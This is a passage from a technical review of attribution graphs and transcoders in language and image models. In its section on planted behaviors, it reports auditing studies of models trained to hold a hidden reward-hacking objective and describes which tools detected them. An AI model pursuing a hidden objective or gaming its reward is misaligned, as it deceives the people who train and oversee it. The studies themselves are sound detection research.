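Lange and colleagues thought the most promising fix to try next was a change to the sparsity penalty. The new penalty would sum the lengths of a feature's individual output vectors, so the penalty for N equal vectors would be about N times the penalty for one. They had not tested this change when they first described it. A reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active features were distributed across layers, so the fix may not be enough.

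Another proposal is to let each feature contribute only to the next few layers. This would rule out shortcuts that skip most of a model and reduce the compute needed for training. It wouldn't solve the XOR problem, though, because the shortcut there reaches only from the first layer to the second.

### The greater-than mechanism in GPT-2 small

The third test uses a trained language model, GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model tends to complete the date with a number greater than 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this behavior in 2023 and found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried to find the same mechanism with an attribution graph. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodfire's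 work as one of the few existing applications of cross-layer transcoders.

The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the 16 features with the strongest connections to each of the ten most likely outputs. They then changed the starting year in the prompt and measured how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible final year.

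Some results resembled the earlier findings. The graph had many paths from the starting year to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Several influential features promoted larger years and suppressed smaller ones. The strongest input to the answer "18" was a layer-8 feature whose top text examples contained later years in a series of dates, including one in Roman numerals.

The match was much less clear when the starting year changed. The layer-8 feature promoted years after 12, and especially those after 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. The neurons in the earlier study had depended more on the starting year. By contrast, one other feature affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, so these two looked more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

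Goodfire also found features with no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even years after odd ones and also responded to phrases such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of 5. A third, ranked 14th of 137 in influence, promoted small numbers and suppressed large ones, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

The choice of prompt may explain part of the mismatch. For a war that began in 1711, "promote years after 12" and "promote years after the starting year" have nearly the same effect, so a graph of that prompt can't distinguish them. A set of narrow features could still perform the general comparison if different ones were active for different starting years. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might remove some distracting features. The measure of each feature's effect may also contribute to the mismatch, because it adds up only the feature's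 direct contributions to the output, not its effects through other features.

Goodfire concludes that cross-layer transcoders can find relevant structure without the earlier study's laborious experiments, but may divide the mechanism differently. That seems fair for the individual features. The comparison tests the graph itself less well, because it mostly examined how features affect the output rather than whether the arrows between features were correct.

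A published circuit is also a weaker standard than a network with weights set by hand. In the XOR network, a graph that omits the second step certainly departs from the mechanism. In GPT-2 small, the parity feature could be an artifact of the transcoder or a real part of the model that Hanna and colleagues missed. Their experiments had limitations, and Goodfire describes the mechanism as only partially reverse-engineered. Agreement between the two methods is still useful evidence, but disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

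### Jacobians of larger transcoders

Later researchers have used Jacobians to check transcoders on language models, where the true steps are unknown. The usual score is the cosine similarity between the two tables, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found that larger transcoders for the 18-layer research model seemed to score worse. They propose a replacement in which each active part applies a small matrix to the input instead of adding a fixed vector to the output, so one part can represent a family of related calculations. A transcoder, for example, might need separate features for "6 + 9 ends in 5" and "7 + 8 ends in 5". The new design had substantially higher Jacobian similarity for the same number of active parts. The work is preliminary, and graphs built this way are harder to use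 because their arrows also have to show which matrices carried the effect.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, investigated why some transcoders partly match the Jacobian. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, a per-layer transcoder scored about 0.3 for similarity. Nearly all of this came from features that closely copied a single MLP neuron, which scored about 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. The copies were also more likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random seed.

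Olah's argument about shared neurons implies that even a good transcoder might score well below 1, so the 0.3 is hard to judge alone. The contrast with 0.05 suggests that many of the remaining features help predict the MLP's output without following its calculation, at least for small changes to the input. Some of these features may still be useful. In a case study on the word "red", features that combined two to four neurons had a clearer meaning than the neurons themselves.

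Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature contributed to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. This finding is consistent with the XOR result, but the evidence is indirect, because a real feature that several layers compute together might not resemble a single neuron either.

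### A language model with known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) offer a test case between hand-built networks and ordinary language models. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of structure transcoders are meant to find. Training determined the weights, so nobody chose the model's overall algorithm, but the parts of each MLP are known exactly.

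They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and of active features. For each true output vector, they found the most similar learned one. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder also scored higher in several other settings and designs, which supports using transcoders over sparse autoencoders to study calculations.

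The transcoder's score is still low for such favorable conditions. The transcoder had the same form and size as the MLP, and its normalized prediction error was only 0.01, yet a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Because 0.709 is an average, some neurons may have matched almost perfectly and others poorly. The experiment also covered only one layer, so it tested the features from which a graph could be built, but not the arrows between them or the shortcuts of a cross-layer transcoder.

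## What can be checked in a large network

Goodfire could compare its graph of GPT-2 small with an earlier study of the same behavior, but no such study exists for most behaviors of a large language model. Researchers can still check whether the replacement model gives the same outputs as the original, how much of a graph is unexplained error, and whether changing a feature in the original network has the effects the graph predicts.

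### Agreement with the original network

Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on only about half of the test prompts, but those prompts were fairly hard. The team took random passages from a public text collection and kept those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On such prompts, a small error can easily make a different token the most likely.

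Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report much higher agreement. They studied how four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, store and retrieve facts about a user. Their replacement models, built from per-layer transcoders, chose the same next token as the originals on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts. Each percentage is based on 150 prompts, so the best and worst models differ by only two prompts.

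These figures aren't comparable with the 50%. Mao and colleagues' prompts all follow a few templates and stop just before the first word of the answer. In one of the three tasks, that word is one of four commands, such as "update" or "delete". Agreement on such prompts is weak evidence of agreement on ordinary text.

The two teams may also have run different tests. Ameisen and colleagues left out the error terms that correct a replacement model on a given prompt. Mao and colleagues use error terms when they build graphs, but don't say whether they kept them in the agreement test. A replacement model with error terms and recorded attention patterns automatically matches the original, apart from rounding. Mao and colleagues cite the 98.7% agreement for their smallest model as proof that poor transcoders can't explain why they found no circuit for extracting facts in it, but the figure can't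 support that argument if it includes error terms.

The two measurements gave different results on an image generator. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], which turns a text prompt into an image in four denoising steps. When they replaced 32 MLPs with transcoders at every step, the network's final representation of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with the original. When they kept the error terms and replaced the MLPs at only one step, the average was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step. Replacing the MLPs at one step instead of four accounts for some of the difference.

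Matching the most likely token is also a coarse test. A replacement passes even if it gives a token a probability of 40% where the original gives 90%, as long as no other token scores higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead compared all the output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active MLP neurons for each token and trained a simple linear correction for the MLP's output. This brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Further corrections improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. So part of what a transcoder reproduces seems to have little effect on the model's predictions, and low reconstruction error doesn't show that a transcoder has captured the parts that do affect them.

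### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens instead of ending at an error term. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that doesn't come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

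An example graph has four nodes: an input token T, a feature F, an error term E and the output O. The table shows what share of each node's input comes from each source, ignoring signs.

| Receiving node | From T | From F | From E |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| O | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The only path from T to O goes through F and has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The error term reaches O directly, with a strength of 0.2, and through F, with a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, for a total of 0.6. The replacement score is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40.

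For completeness, O has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.8, its influence on O. The score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

Completeness is higher because it gives full credit for the arrow from F to O, even though half of F's own input is unexplained.

The replacement score also falls as paths get longer. If every node receives 80% of its input from explained sources, completeness is 0.80 for any path length, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for two steps and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for four. Ameisen and colleagues' scores for one prompt show a similar pattern. Switching from a cross-layer transcoder to per-layer transcoders lowered completeness only from 0.80 to 0.78, but lowered the replacement score from 0.61 to 0.37. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

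Shorter paths could therefore explain much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage, and a path can be short because the transcoder has skipped a real step. The lookup table that Lange and colleagues found in their XOR test reproduced every output perfectly. A graph built from it would have no error terms, so it would score 1 on both measures despite omitting half the mechanism.

A graph with unreadable nodes can also easily get a perfect score. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1. Scores are informative only when comparing graphs with a similar number of active features. Pruning a graph lowers its scores because removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

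Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than the scores above, but the models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't show that these graphs are more accurate.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) provides a case in which higher scores made little practical difference. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the paper's program sorted 458 features from Gemma 2 2B into eight named groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had previously grouped 21 features, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30.

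They then used each set of groups to change the model's answer. Starting from a prompt about a city in another state, they suppressed the features for that state and amplified the ones for Texas, Dallas and Austin. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. The 437 additional features raised both scores considerably but hardly improved control over the answer.

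### Changing features in the original network

If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a certain word more likely, a researcher can suppress A in the original network and measure what happens to B, C and the word. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the effect on B is nearly guaranteed while attention patterns are held fixed, because the arrow from A to B was calculated from the same weights that carry the change. The later effects, on C and the word, are the real test of the graph.

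In the attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "36+59=", one path handles the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for sums ending in 5 weakened, while those for sums near 92 hardly changed. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the last place would have given 92. The graph correctly separated the two paths, but it couldn't be used to predict exact answers.

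They also tested graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts, by ablating every feature in the graph and measuring how much the activation of each later feature changed. The average rank correlation between these changes and the influence of one feature on another in the graph, added up over all paths, was 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others, though some of the agreement may come from direct effects that were nearly guaranteed. The comparison also ignored signs, so a feature that excites another would count as a match even if the graph showed it inhibiting it.

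In another test, the team made the same change in the original network and in the corrected replacement model on which the graph is based, then compared how the two responded. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the changes, and larger transcoders did somewhat worse. The team suspects that the differences arise partly because the replacement model uses recorded normalization factors, which would have changed in the original. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects between nearby layers than between distant ones.

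### Perturbation tests in an image generator

FLUX.1[schnell] processes text and image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues' transcoders cover 16 of its 57 layers. Each graph shows why one feature is active, not how the model produces the whole image.

In each of 86 graphs, they chose the 30 most influential features, ablated them one at a time in the original network, and measured the effect on the other 29. This gave 870 pairs of features per graph. They then compared each measured effect with the influence shown in the graph.

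| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mazur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 prompts | 86 graphs |
| Features ablated | Every feature in the graph | The 30 most influential |
| Attention patterns | Held fixed | Free to change |
| Rank correlation | Average 0.72 | Median 0.69 for image features, 0.56 for text features |

Mazur and colleagues describe their image result as comparable to the earlier 0.72. Their test was harder in one respect, because an ablation could also change where the network attended. Individual graphs ranged from 0.35 to 0.90 for image features, so a good average is weak evidence that any single graph is reliable.

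A graph with small error terms doesn't necessarily predict ablations better. Error terms supplied only 3.5% of the target's input on average in the graphs of text features, compared with 30% for image features, yet the text graphs had the lower rank correlation. Mazur and colleagues attribute this mainly to pairs with weak or moderate influence, whose order was hard to predict. Ordinary linear correlation, which depends more on the strongest pairs, was about the same for both.

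One of their interventions tested a prediction about timing. In graphs of 20 image features, the text stream supplied about 90% of the influence at the first step and 5% at the last, so changing text features should work only in the early steps. When the team suppressed the text features for "cat" during the first two steps, the cat disappeared from 72% of images. In 36 attempts, the same change during the last two steps never removed it. People who didn't know which images had been altered judged the results. Earlier research had already found that text matters mostly in the early steps, so the finding wasn't new, but the prediction from the graphs could still have been wrong.

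In another experiment, the team compared features chosen from a graph with features chosen in simpler ways. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt specifies a white one. They suppressed a feature for red and three others, and a person judged 240 images for each way of choosing the other three.

| Features suppressed | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
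| Only the feature for red | 56% | 0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0% |
| Plus three that are often active along with it | 77% | 22% |
| Plus three chosen from the graph | 82% | 14% |

The difference between 82% and 77% isn't statistically significant. The graph's features did better mainly because they destroyed fewer objects, but when an AI model judged the same images, that difference was smaller and also not significant. The results were clearer for a related generator, FLUX.1[dev]. Among images that started with the wrong color, the AI model judged that the graph's features corrected 82% and the often co-active features 63%. The graph was useful in this comparison, but on the original network a simple statistic did nearly as well.

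### What these checks miss

Holding attention fixed can leave the most interesting part of a computation out of an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that responds to text after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer, because that step determined where the model attended, and the graph takes attention as given. A perturbation test that also holds attention fixed would confirm this graph without revealing the omission.

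Error terms can hide the cause of a behavior too. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words. A safety researcher might most want an explanation for unusual inputs like this one, but a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do badly on them.

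Graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher has to know that the suppressed features exist and add them to the graph.

Ablating one feature can have little effect because others do the same job or become active to compensate. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that this matters more in larger models. They measured how much more the probability of the model's answer changed when they ablated features from a circuit than when they ablated random ones. For extracting facts, the difference in the 4-billion-weight model was 0.70 with 10 features and 0.72 with 100. In the 8-billion-weight model, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36, so ablating only 10 features would have underestimated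 the circuit's effect. Mao and colleagues describe these interventions as changes to the replacement model. Mazur and colleagues didn't intervene on the replacement model because a graph necessarily agrees with the one it was built from.

Researchers often make very large changes to feature activations to get a visible effect. Mazur and colleagues multiplied activations by −80 in the color experiment, though the features in their transcoders never have negative activations. Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default and searched for a better value when that failed. Such experiments show how a feature's direction can affect the output, which may differ from how the feature affected it on the original prompt.

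Controls can at least show that the effect isn't due to the size of the change alone. In Birardi and Paulo's experiment, random features from the same layers never produced the answer "Austin". Features chosen for their influence in the graph, without regard to meaning, produced it for at most 6 of the 49 states. The experiment therefore supports the names given to the groups more than it supports the graph's influence scores. The method worked much less well on some subjects, redirecting 73% of answers about state capitals but only 19% of those about painters.

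Published examples are rarely a random sample. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on cases where attention wasn't central and found many others where the graphs were "essentially useless". The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They acknowledge that the 86 graphs in their ablation test came from these case studies, so the correlations might be lower for graphs chosen at random.

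### Behaviors planted in language models

Researchers can also plant a behavior in a full-size language model and ask others to find it, as Casper and colleagues did with triggers in an image classifier. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about errors made by reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective.

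Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tested the model's behavior and searched its training data. The result shows that access to more than the model's answers helped, but not how much the autoencoders contributed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* includes attribution graphs for a model with the same kind of hidden goal. The features involved were closely tied to the model's representation of its role as an assistant. The researchers already knew the goal, so they were not testing whether the graphs could have revealed it.

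*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models and 14 kinds of hidden behavior. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and examine the answers. Some tools produced good evidence when used on their own but didn't make the agent more successful. Behaviors planted with invented documents were easier to find than those planted with example conversations, so success depends partly on the training method.

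These tests have an advantage over tests on small networks because the rest of the model developed through ordinary training, and investigators have to find the relevant features among very many others. Researchers can also count failures, as they can with planted faults in image networks.

Training a model to have a hidden goal doesn't give investigators a correct graph to compare theirs with, because the designers know what they trained the model to do but not which features and connections produce the behavior. An investigator could identify the goal from a single revealing feature even if every arrow in the graph were wrong. An accurate graph of one prompt might also fail to reveal the goal if the model wasn't pursuing it there.

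### Carrying results from small networks to large ones

The best reason to test methods on small networks is that a failure there can refute a general claim. For example, the absolute-value and XOR tests show that a transcoder can have accurate outputs without using the same steps as the network. There is also little reason to trust a method on a large network, where only some of the possible inputs are available, if it fails on a network with a handful of neurons and every possible input available.

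How far a failure in a small network carries over to a large one depends on its cause. The sparsity penalty that favors shortcuts in the XOR network has the same formula in a large network, so it favors them there too. Lange and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In contrast, a method that fails because a handmade color detector has almost no gradient may still work well on trained networks, so a small network isn't always an easier case.

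Success on a small network is weaker evidence. Each value in the XOR network has its own place in the residual stream, but features in large models are thought to share directions, which is called superposition. Ameisen and colleagues found an effect of superposition when they calculated the connections between features directly from the weights. A significant proportion of even the strongest positive connections joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. A method that infers circuits from weights could work perfectly on a compiled transformer but list many connections that a large model never uses.

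Results can also change with the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. This problem may never appear in a small network with a small transcoder.

Even two large networks can give different results. Mazur and colleagues repeated their study of the text stream's influence in two other image generators. In FLUX.1[dev], the stream's share fell from 78% at the start to 6% near the end, much as in FLUX.1[schnell]. In SD3.5-medium, it fell from about 92% to only 36%. The finding carried over only partly between generators with similar designs, so a good result on an eight-neuron circuit is weak evidence about either.

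Some tasks are simple enough that researchers can check part of their interpretation of a large model. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems from 0+0 to 99+99 and recorded when each feature was active. This exposed mistakes in labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Because the check uses a language model trained in the ordinary way, it avoids the main objections to toy networks. However, it doesn't test whether the arrows in an attribution diagram are right, and few topics have inputs that anyone can list in full. The team expected labeling errors to be worse for features related to refusing requests.

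### Views in late 2026

Researchers were still debating which parts of a network a graph should show. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than individual neurons on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski, working with Anthropic, concluded in October 2026 that neurons are a better basis for interpretability than commonly assumed. They didn't reject transcoders, which were far better at representing specific two-word phrases. They called for better ways to identify structure that the model uses but that doesn't correspond to single neurons.

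*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey written mostly by university researchers, discusses how to combine evidence about a model's mechanisms with tests of its behavior. It warns that "safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly".
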